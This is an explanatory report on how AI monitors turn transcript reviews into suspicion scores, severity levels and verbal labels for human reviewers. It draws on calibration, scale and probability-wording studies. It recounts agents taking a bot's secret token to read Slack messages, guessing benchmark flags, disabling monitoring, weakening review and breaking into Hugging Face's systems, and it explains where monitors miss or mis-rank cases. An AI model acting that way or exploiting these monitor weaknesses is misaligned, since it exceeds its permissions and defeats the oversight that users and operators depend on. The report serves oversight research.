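# How AI Monitors Report Suspicion to Human Reviewers: Scores, Labels and Evidence

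## What a monitor reports and what the reviewer has to decide

An AI monitor is an automated system, usually a language model, that reads the record of what another AI system did and judges whether something went wrong. AI companies run monitors on their own models' work, and organisations that test AI run them on test records. They do this mainly because nobody has the staff to read every session. An AI agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files and operate other software by itself) may take hundreds of steps in a single session. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, had run too many tests to check each transcript for cheating by hand, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025).

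Monitors make mistakes, so a human reviewer often decides what to do about a monitor's judgement. The monitor's report may be a number, a word such as "high", a category, a paragraph of reasons, a pointer to the suspicious lines, or several of these. Reviewers depend on the report because they don't have time to read every record in full, so the choice of format matters.

### One case from start to finish

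OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes several sessions that the company's monitor flagged. In these simulated sessions, the new model continued past tasks from OpenAI staff while another model imitated the responses of the software tools. In one session, the user asked why a system was sending duplicate notifications. The agent looked inside the settings of a running service, found a bot's secret token, and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, as if it were that service. The user had asked for debugging, but nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed the agent to extract the credential.

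Suppose an agent did the same in live work, under a monitor that gives scores from 0 to 1. The monitor reads the request, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results, and returns 0.7. The operator has set a threshold of 0.5, so the case goes into a reviewer's queue. If it had scored 0.4, no person would have seen it. The reviewer can investigate, perhaps by asking the engineer whether the agent had permission and by checking what else the agent read. The reviewer can also block the agent by stopping it and cancelling the token, or dismiss the case. Dismissing it would be right if the engineer owns the service and had agreed to this in another conversation.

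The reviewer does not have to be a security specialist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built for a long-running model in limited internal use. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users know what they asked for, which helps them judge the alarm, but they also want the task finished.

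OpenAI has another arrangement for alerts that page its researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A responder therefore mainly needs to check quickly for an innocent explanation, and the place in the transcript where the agent took the token helps more with that than the 0.7 score.

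### The basic terms

The 0.7 is a suspicion score, a number for how suspicious the monitor rates the case. It resembles a probability, but it shouldn't be treated as one until it has been checked against outcomes. The check is to count how many of the sessions that scored 0.7 were real problems. If about 70% were, and the match is as good at other scores, the monitor is well calibrated. If only 10 out of 40 were, then 0.7 means 25% in practice, and a reviewer who reads it as 70% will overreact. A verbal label is a word or phrase that stands for a level, such as "likely" or "high". Some reports use a combined format, which gives a label and a number together, such as "likely (60–90%)".

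Discrimination, a different property, is how well the scores separate real problems from harmless sessions, regardless of the scores' actual values. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real problems caught against the share of harmless sessions flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen real problem scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, with a tie counting as half.

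For example, suppose two real problems score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless sessions score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a real problem with a harmless session. The real problem has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Halving all five scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5, which used to catch both real problems, now catches neither. So a monitor can rank cases well even if its scores can't be taken literally.

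Four more terms describe what happens once there is a threshold. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 sessions with these results:

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are real problems, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Reviewers see only the 65 flagged sessions in the top row. The positive predictive value is the share of those that are real problems, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The other 75% of flags are false, even though the false-positive rate is 5%, because that rate is a share of harmless sessions rather than of flags. The proportion of false flags is even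 higher where real problems are rarer.

Real base rates differ widely between settings. CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the project, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice. On two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), each type of successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs. On an internal benchmark about exploiting software flaws, it appeared in 4.8%.

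For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce had AI judges assess about 8,600 transcripts of real coding work. The judges found severe "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of the transcripts from a public dataset and 0.0% of those from Transluce's own work. Transluce and CAISI both relied on AI to find cases, so missed cases and false alarms can shift their estimated base rates. CAISI had people validate the successful cheating that its tool found, which addresses false alarms but not missed cases, so Hamin and Edelman give their percentages as lower bounds.

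### Probability, severity and urgency

If the reviewer's screen shows only the word "high", that could mean the problem is probably real, that it would be very bad if it were real (its severity), or that someone should look at it immediately. A problem is often high in one of these senses but not in another, as two kinds of behaviour from the CAISI and OpenAI records illustrate.

Cybench is a benchmark made from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to find a secret string called the flag. Agents often tried to guess the flag from words in the puzzle instead of solving it. CAISI found this in every model it checked, and in some models on most attempts. When an agent submits a series of guesses, a monitor can report the guessing with near certainty, but the test result is still sound because the guesses never worked.

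At the other extreme, OpenAI's monitor grades severity from 0 to 4 and reserves level 4 for behaviour that looks like part of a broader misaligned plan, meaning one that goes against what the people in charge intend. According to the OpenAI system card, every level-4 flag up to September 2026 had been a false positive, outside artificial tests of the monitor. The next one is therefore probably false too, but it would still be reckless to give it low priority.

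A reviewer who sorts by probability will read the guessed flags first, and one who sorts by severity will read the supposed plan first. If both cases are labeled "high", the reviewer cannot tell which is probable and which is severe. Multiplying probability by severity also hides the difference. On an invented harm scale, a 95% chance of a harm of size 1 and a 1% chance of a harm of size 95 both give 0.95. The first case might need only a note in a log, while someone needs to check whether the second is real.

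Urgency depends on how much worse things can get before a reviewer reads the report. CAISI was searching historical logs. Cheating there can spoil a published comparison between models, which is serious, but reading the transcript two days later does little extra harm. If the agent is still running, a two-day delay may be far too long.

OpenAI's examples of severity level 3 include deleting data from cloud storage without approval and uploading potentially sensitive data to a service the company has not approved. If the deletion is finished, stopping the agent will not restore the data, though a quick response may help with recovery. If the upload is half finished, stopping the agent right away may keep the other half private. Both cases have the same severity level, so a reviewer who can handle only one alert at a time would also need to know whether stopping the agent could still prevent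 harm.

### Two formats in use

OpenAI's format centres on severity. In the simulation with past staff work, the monitor assigned each task a category of misaligned behaviour and a severity level from 0 to 4. The company now tracks 11 categories. Low levels cover behaviour such as an agent overstating its confidence. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Besides the deletions and uploads, OpenAI's examples include switching off monitoring systems and disguising actions to get around security controls.

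According to the OpenAI system card, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above across 54,218 tasks, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received flags at level 1 or 2 on 13.62% of its tasks, or about 7,400. A team that reviewed only level 3 and above would therefore read 34 cases instead of more than 7,000.

These are counts of flags, however, and a severity level doesn't measure how likely a flag is to be right. OpenAI lists the agent that took the bot's token among its level-3 cases. The record left little doubt about what the agent did, but it was unclear whether the agent had permission. The "3" indicates how serious the act was if it was unauthorised, and the reviewer still has to decide whether it was.

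CAISI's tool for detecting cheating on benchmarks gives a language model the transcript, information about the task, and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each kind of cheating it finds, the model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI calls these models "reviewers", but in this report's terms they are monitors, because people check their findings afterwards. Several models judge each transcript independently, and the tool combines their scores. CAISI's published results cover detections with an average score of 5 or more.

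It would be a mistake to read a suspicion score of 7 on this scale as a 70% probability without checking scores against confirmed cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* makes such a check possible by advising evaluators to store the labels that people assign during review and reuse them for validation.

The message numbers let a reviewer go straight to the passage in question. CAISI found this useful partly because it had started with deliberately "overzealous" monitors, for example by asking them to flag any internet search. It preferred removing false positives by hand to missing a type of cheating altogether, which only works if reviewers can recognise each false positive quickly.

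Averaging over several models gave CAISI a more graded confidence and reduced the effect of one model's occasional error, but it also hides disagreement between models. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same average as 9, 5 and 1, although a reviewer might want to know about the sharp disagreement in the second set. While developing the tool, CAISI used such disagreements to find unclear rules in its instructions. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that it has since contributed several of its practices to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on building transcript review tools.

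In the CAISI format, a model can also attach an "unintended solution" flag when cheating led directly to a successful result. This separates an agent that looked up the answer online from one that guessed and failed. CAISI's reviewers therefore see a confidence rating and whether the cheating mattered, while OpenAI's levels give a finer scale of harm but no stated confidence. Neither format has a separate scale for urgency. CAISI was working on old logs and had little need of one. OpenAI ties its 30-minute rule to the most severe alerts, so it uses severity to indicate urgency as well, which is sensible as long as the most severe cases are also the most urgent.

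### What makes one format better than another

Reviewers can understand a report and still make the wrong decision, so asking whether they understand or like its format is useful but not enough to judge it. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Nobody can know whether a differently written alert would have changed the decision in June, but this one could have scored well on a test of comprehension alone,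 because it was genuine and responders found the source of the activity.

The better standard is whether reviewers act correctly, both when the problem is real and when the alarm is false. A comparison of formats has to count these cases separately. If a format makes reviewers more suspicious of everything, they will stop more real problems but also interrupt more harmless work. If it makes them follow the monitor blindly (over-reliance), they will repeat all its errors. A single accuracy figure can hide how many real problems reviewers miss. In the example of 1,000 sessions, a reviewer who dismissed all 65 flags without opening them would be right 49 times, an accuracy of 75%, but would let through all 16 real problems the monitor had caught.

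## How a language model produces a suspicion score

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. In a suspicion score of 7 out of 10, the 7 is a token picked this way. How useful the score is depends on how the operator asks for it and whether the operator also uses the probabilities the model computed at that step.

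Most of the evidence comes from two related tasks, in which a model either grades other models' answers, as a "judge", or answers a question and rates its own confidence. Monitors read much longer records and look for much rarer things, so the figures below show what kinds of error to expect but not how large a particular monitor's errors will be.

### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a suspicion score is to ask the model for one. The prompt describes a scale and the model writes "7" or "85%" (or a word such as "likely", which brings other problems). This works with any model and takes one call, but the operator has to check what the number refers to. If a monitor gives a verdict and then its confidence, the confidence is about the verdict, so "harmless, 95% confident" means a suspicion score of 0.05. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun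 and Geng, 2026) gives the conversion for a stated confidence c. The score is c if the verdict is "problem" and 1 − c if it is "harmless". In tests of nine models on three sets of yes/no tasks, stated confidence ranked cases surprisingly well after this conversion. The paper argues that stated confidence has a bad reputation partly because some studies skip this step.

A single answer also depends on chance, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate the same answers ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning the judge for Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, with nothing changed moved the overall score by about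 a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. These changes mostly cancel out in a benchmark's overall score, but reviewers see individual cases, so a session near the threshold might reach a person on one run and not on the next.

The second way is to ask the model several times and average the answers. This reduces random variation but not errors the model makes every time. Using several different models, as CAISI does, reduces those errors only if the models make different mistakes. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six small judge models, which limits how much averaging can help.

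The third way is to ask the model for a plain verdict several times and use the share of runs that flag the session as the score. If eight of ten runs flag it, the score is 0.8. With four runs, the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The fourth way uses the token probabilities directly. The operator reads off the probability of each allowed score, rescales these so that they sum to 1, and takes the weighted average, or expected value:

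expected score = Σ s × p(s), summed over every score s on the scale.

Suppose a monitor scores two sessions from 0 to 10, with these probabilities for the score token:

| | Probabilities | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Session A | 7: 40%, 8: 35%, 9: 25% | 7 | 7.85 |
| Session B | 7: 40%, 4: 35%, 2: 25% | 7 | 4.70 |

The expected score for session A is 7 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.35 + 9 × 0.25 = 7.85. For session B it is 7 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.25 = 4.70. A monitor that reports only the most likely token gives both sessions a 7. With a cut-off of 5 on the expected score, only session A goes to a reviewer. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores.

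The expected score is usually more accurate than the score given by the most likely token. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge pairs of answers for which the preferred answer was already known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and types of task.

In the yes/no version of this method, the operator divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the plain verdict as a one-bit degradation of this number, since it shows only whether the number is above or below one half. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, however, the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and they matched people's ratings less well than a weighted average over a longer scale did.

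Two practical problems limit the use of token probabilities. First, many commercial services do not return them, and the one that *Auditing the Judge* examined returns them only for the 20 most likely tokens, which can cover a 0–10 scale but not all of 0–100. Second, if a model explains its reasoning before it scores, it has usually reached a conclusion by the time it gives the score, and the probabilities concentrate on one number. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time in experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the average spread of its scores fell from about 10% of the scale without reasoning to 4% with it. Dropping the reasoning often made the expected score more accurate, especially for the smaller models. An operator might still keep the reasoning because reviewers may want to read it.

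*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared the methods on one model, Qwen3-32B, and four text-classification tasks. AUROC here measures how well the confidence estimates separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The cost is relative to asking for an answer without a confidence estimate.

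| Method | AUROC | Share of answers on the five commonest values | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated once | 0.661 | 92% | 1.7× |
| Stated four times, averaged | 0.678 | 45% | 6.8× |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 100% | 4.0× |
| Stated once, digits weighted by token probability | 0.670 | 1% | 1.7× |

The last method added the expected values of the tens digit and the units digit, each calculated separately. It performed almost as well as the averaged version at a quarter of the cost.

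Agreement did worst in this comparison, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the most informative single signal it measured, with about twice the resolution of stated confidence for about ten times the computation. The number of samples may explain part of the difference, since four votes provide little information. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which method does best can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers. No method is best everywhere, but where token probabilities are available, the weighted score is a sensible first choice because it needs almost no extra computation.

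### Round numbers and the choice of scale

The "five commonest values" column in the table reflects how little of the scale models use when asked for a number from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model answered and then gave its confidence as a whole number. Depending on the model, the three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of all confidence scores, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

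Dai and Wang then changed only the scale in the prompt. They measured how much of the information available in a model's performance its confidence captured, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Of the five ranges they tried (0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100), 0–20 did best for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this measure from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick.

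Models favored round numbers even on unusual scales. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up between 71% and 83% of the answers, depending on the model. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models still answered near the top, and their confidence scores became much less informative. Dai and Wang suspect that models favor round numbers because these appear so often in training text. In the two open models they examined, multiples of five accounted for more than 90% of the probability among the most likely tokens on the 0–100 scale.

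In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the numerical range given to a judge model affects its scores. They kept the answers, criteria and judge the same, changed only the range, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale, so the results should have matched. They tested 13 ranges, mostly with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and ran a smaller comparison across 17 judge models. 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's scores differed by more than 10 points from those it gave on a 0–5 scale. Scores moved more often on tasks that called for qualitative judgement than on tasks with a checkable answer, and deciding whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious looks more like a qualitative judgement.

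The width of the scale had some effect on the scores. When Kim and colleagues widened a scale from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–100 scale fell from 16.0% to 9.6%. Starting the scale somewhere other than zero also mattered. On a set of science questions, 17.0% of scores on a 3–15 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–5 scale, compared with 6.9% of scores on a 0–10 scale.

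The exact end points could matter far more. On a scale of 6.0–7.0, 16.0% of scores were more than 10 points away from their 0–100 values, compared with 81.5% on the equally wide scale of 6.2–7.2. On the second scale, the judge gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It apparently used 7.0 as the top mark, but a 7.0 on a scale that ends at 7.2 converts to 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the disagreement on a set of mathematics problems from 64.8% to 3.2%. The instruction helped less on open-ended chat questions, where disagreement fell from 97.1% to 71.6%.

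In both studies, models kept to familiar round numbers instead of stretching their answers to fit an unusual range, and rescaling the scores afterwards did not make two scales equivalent. Kim and colleagues' work does not confirm that 0–20 is the best scale, because they did not test it and mostly measured how far scores moved rather than how well each scale separated good answers from bad ones.

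Other results conflict. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges agreed most closely with people on a 0–5 scale and least on 0–10, while Dai and Wang found 0–5 the worst of their five ranges for every model. Liu and colleagues found that each of five ranges was best for at least one combination of judge and task. An operator would do well to use a scale that starts at zero and ends on a round number, explain what the top score means, and compare a few such scales on its own cases. The rest of the request is worth testing too, because Chally and Jenish (2026) found in *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* that the wording of the score request changed how well a monitor's suspicion scores discriminated on agent transcripts.

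### What ties cost a reviewer

Bunching matters when reviewers can't read everything. Suppose a monitor gives 60 sessions the same top score of 95, 12 of them are real problems, and reviewers have time to read 20. The score doesn't help them choose among the 60. If they choose at random, they will find 20/60 × 12 = 4 real problems on average and leave 8 unread. If a finer score put all 12 real problems in the top 30, reading 20 of those 30 at random would find 8 on average. If the queue instead breaks ties by arrival time, sessions late in the day may never be read.

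Token probabilities often contain the information needed to break a tie. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of the pairs that Wang, Zhang and Choi gave it. Within those tied pairs, the expected score was higher for the preferred answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. With 99 points instead of nine, GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20%, although the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 35% to 24%.

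Ties also limit where an operator can put the threshold, because tied cases have to go to a reviewer together or not at all. In an example from Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values when sorting film reviews. If the operator set aside the least confident 23.6% of answers, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To get past 98%, the operator had to set aside 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Weighting the digits by token probability reduced this to 28.1%. In a monitoring queue, a jump like the one from 23.6% to 39.7% could mean hundreds of extra sessions to read for a very small gain.

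An operator without token probabilities can break a large question into smaller ones. Sun and colleagues asked ten yes/no sub-questions about each case and combined the answers with logistic regression, which learns from labelled cases how much weight to give each answer. For GPT-4o-mini on one task, this raised the number of usable threshold levels from 2 to 228. The method takes ten calls instead of one, and it can make the ranking worse. On one reading task, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence scored 0.976 on a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect, but the combined sub-questions scored only 0.772. An operator can also break ties by ranking the case with the higher severity first, which needs no extra calls if the monitor already reports severity.

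### Commitment and earlier scores

Even a finely graded score may measure something other than the chance of a problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had a model answer a question and rate its confidence, without being told that a second stage would follow. The model was then shown its answer and either committed to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the confidence rating predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

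Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning. The confidence they stated as a number predicted the decision much better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC gap of 0.20. The gap was only about 0.02 for token probabilities, which also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The gap for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models.

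Such a gap can arise even if a model's stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict very well whether it answers. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance, which is difficult to explain if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness.

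This result may not carry over to monitors, which rate another system's conduct, because these models were rating their own answers to exam-style questions. If it does, a 9 out of 10 partly means the monitor would make the same accusation again. Asking it "are you sure?" would then add little, and a reviewer would learn more by checking the transcript or using a second monitor that hasn't seen the first one's answer.

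Operators may run monitors in a chain, with a cheap model screening everything and a stronger one rechecking what looks odd. The second monitor's score depends a good deal on whether it has seen the first one's answer. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score affects a judge. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from below the pass mark.

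Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the extra information reduced the overall effect on scores. In a separate test on a company's labelled data, an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections the judge would otherwise have made.

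All the prior scores in the grading experiment were low, so it shows that a prior score can lower a new one but doesn't test whether a high score would raise it. The number also came with the revision note and the attempt count, and a closer look at a few cases suggested that the presence of this information mattered more than the exact number. The effect was weakest for code review, which is probably the closest of the four kinds of text to an agent's transcript. Still, a second monitor that sees "earlier score: 2" may clear a session it would otherwise have flagged, and the two low scores would then look like independent agreement. The operator can avoid this by passing on the transcript without the score and combining the numbers afterwards.

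### From a score to a probability

To turn scores into probabilities, an operator needs past cases that people have labelled real or harmless. The most direct method is to group those cases by score and replace each score with the share of cases in its group that were real.

If there are too few cases to fill every group, the operator can fit a curve instead. Temperature scaling, which Sun and colleagues use, converts a score s to log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), divides z by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. The operator chooses the T that makes the labelled outcomes most probable. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which corrects a monitor whose scores are too extreme. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so temperature scaling can't correct a monitor whose scores are too high overall. The curve needs a second number for that,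 which shifts every z up or down by the same amount, and the right shift depends on the base rate.

None of these corrections can separate tied cases. If 60 sessions all scored 95, the correction may convert that score to a 20% chance of being real, but all 60 are still tied. The fitted curve may also be wrong after a change of model, prompt or scale, so the operator has to check it against labelled cases again.

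Those cases are hard to find because real problems are rare. At a base rate of 0.2%, in the middle of the range that CAISI found for cheating on two benchmarks, someone who labels 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts will find about two real problems. Finding 50 would take about 25,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that is more than 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Even 50 is few when spread over ten score levels. If 10 of 40 sessions with the same score contain real problems, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 14% to 40%.

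Labelling only the flagged cases takes much less work, since reviewers read those anyway, but it provides no check on scores below the threshold, where the missed problems are. Operators can also plant artificial problems to get as many labelled cases as they like, but these may be easier to spot than real ones, and the tester chooses what share of the total they make up. Confirmed real cases are scarcest for the most serious behaviour. Outside artificial tests, all of OpenAI's level-4 flags were false, so the company had no confirmed real case to help it work out what a high score at that level means.

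## Words, numbers or both: what readers take a stated probability to mean

Suppose an operator has enough labelled cases to convert a monitor's score into a probability, and the probability for a flagged session is 70%. The reviewer's screen could show "70%", "likely" or "likely (60–90%)". Psychologists have compared these formats for decades, though mostly for medical risks, climate projections and intelligence forecasts rather than AI monitors.

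A writer and a reader can attach different numbers to the same word without noticing. Some physicians let "possible" cover a span of 63 percentage points, according to a review by Dhami and Mandel (2022), *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, cites a study in which numerical translations of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%. If a monitor's designer uses "likely" to mean 80%, but a reviewer who pauses agents at 60% takes it to mean 55%, the reviewer will leave the agent running, even though both would call the case "likely". When a language model picks the word, its usage may differ from both of theirs.

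### Official tables of meanings

Many organisations deal with this by publishing a table that gives each word a range of probabilities. Intelligence agencies adopted such tables after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war (Dhami and Mandel, 2021, *Words or numbers?*). The comparison below shows NATO's five-level table alongside those of the US intelligence standard (ICD 203) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

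| Word (wording varies slightly) | NATO | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost or virtually certain | – | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Highly or very likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Highly or very unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | – | 1–5% | 0–1% |

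NATO calls an 85% probability "likely", while US intelligence calls it "very likely". The differences in wording are larger outside these fields. A side effect that affects 9% of patients is "common" under the European Union's scale for drug leaflets, while an event with a 9% probability is "very unlikely" in an IPCC report.

Panels of experts usually draw up these tables without testing them on readers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) describes a table built from readers' own usage. The researchers asked Americans what numbers they associated with four common phrases, and put each boundary where two neighbouring phrases fitted a probability equally well. "Very likely" then began at 75%, compared with 90% in the IPCC's table. They checked the new ranges against the answers of British and Australian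 readers of IPCC sentences. The new ranges contained more of those readers' best estimates than the official ranges did, but still less than half (about 43%, compared with 27% for British readers and 25% for Australian readers).

### The NATO experiment

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether a table, a number or both would bring readers closer to the intended meaning. They analysed answers from 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant saw the NATO table and then read about a humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians. In the scenario, a senior intelligence analyst forecast whether half of them would survive.

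One group read only that this was "likely". A second read the combined format, which added "a 60%–90% chance" after the word, and a third read the range alone. Other participants got the same three formats for "unlikely" (10–40%). Half of all participants read about civilians dying instead of surviving, which made no detectable difference. The forecast stayed on the screen after the table closed, but participants could reopen the table before the questions began. They then gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind.

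Mandel and Irwin measured agreement in three ways. For example, a reader might see "likely", which NATO defines as 60–90%, and give a best estimate of 65%, a lowest of 50% and a highest of 80%.

- The first measure asks whether the best estimate lies inside the stated range. Here it does.
- The second is the distance from the best estimate to the middle of the stated range. The middle is 75%, so the distance is 10 points.
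- The third, percentage overlap, is the share of the reader's range that lies inside the stated range. The reader's range is 30 points wide and 20 of those points, from 60 to 80, are inside, so the overlap is two thirds.

These are the results for the 902 people who had seen the full table:

| | Word only | Combined | Number only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best estimates inside the stated range | 39.9% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
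| Average distance from the middle | 20.6 points | 14.1 points | 15.0 points |
| Average overlap | 39.8% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| Best estimates of exactly 50% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

Words alone did much worse on every measure than the other two formats, which did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three measures of agreement. The word-only group's median estimates for both "likely" and "unlikely" were about 50%, so the typical reader drew almost no distinction between them.

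Much of this came from people who answered 50%, or within a point of it. They made up 37.2% of the word-only group, compared with 9.0% of the combined-format group and 5.8% of the number-only group. An answer of 50% may mean "even odds" or "no idea". About 11% of the word-only group also put their lowest and highest estimates at the same point, which almost nobody did in the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people do not translate such words into numbers. Leaving out everyone who answered about 50% narrowed the gap between the formats but did not close it.

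The table helped very little. Among participants whose forecast gave only the word, average overlap was 40% if their table included numbers and 33% if it only listed the words in order. The other two measures showed no detectable difference. Participants who reopened the table before answering did better with the word alone, but still worse than people whose forecast included the number. An operator who defines "likely" on a help page should expect a similarly small benefit.

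Numbers did not produce full agreement either. About three in ten readers gave a best estimate outside a numerical range that was on their screen, so neither poor memory nor vague wording can explain the disagreement. Some may have given their own view of the civilians' chances instead of the analyst's. Some were probably confused or careless, since about 19% of all participants placed their best estimate outside their own lowest and highest figures. The first possibility matters for monitoring because reviewers are supposed to disagree with the monitor when the evidence warrants it. A reviewer who reads "70%", looks at the transcript and settles on 30% has not misunderstood the monitor, so agreement with the stated number measures only how well that number was communicated.

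### Does the word add anything to the number?

Earlier research had favored giving the word and the numbers together. In several studies, Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. In one study, readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with no guidance, 19% with a table of the ranges and 30% with the numbers in brackets after the word. Brackets also improved agreement in samples from 24 countries. Agreement with the official ranges was still low in every format, partly because the ranges overlap. Few readers would guess that "likely" officially runs from 66% to 100% and so includes everything that is "very likely".

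Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the test with the US intelligence standard, whose ranges do not overlap. They gave 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, eight statements from real US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. The other groups could click a link to the table of ranges, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets.

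| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

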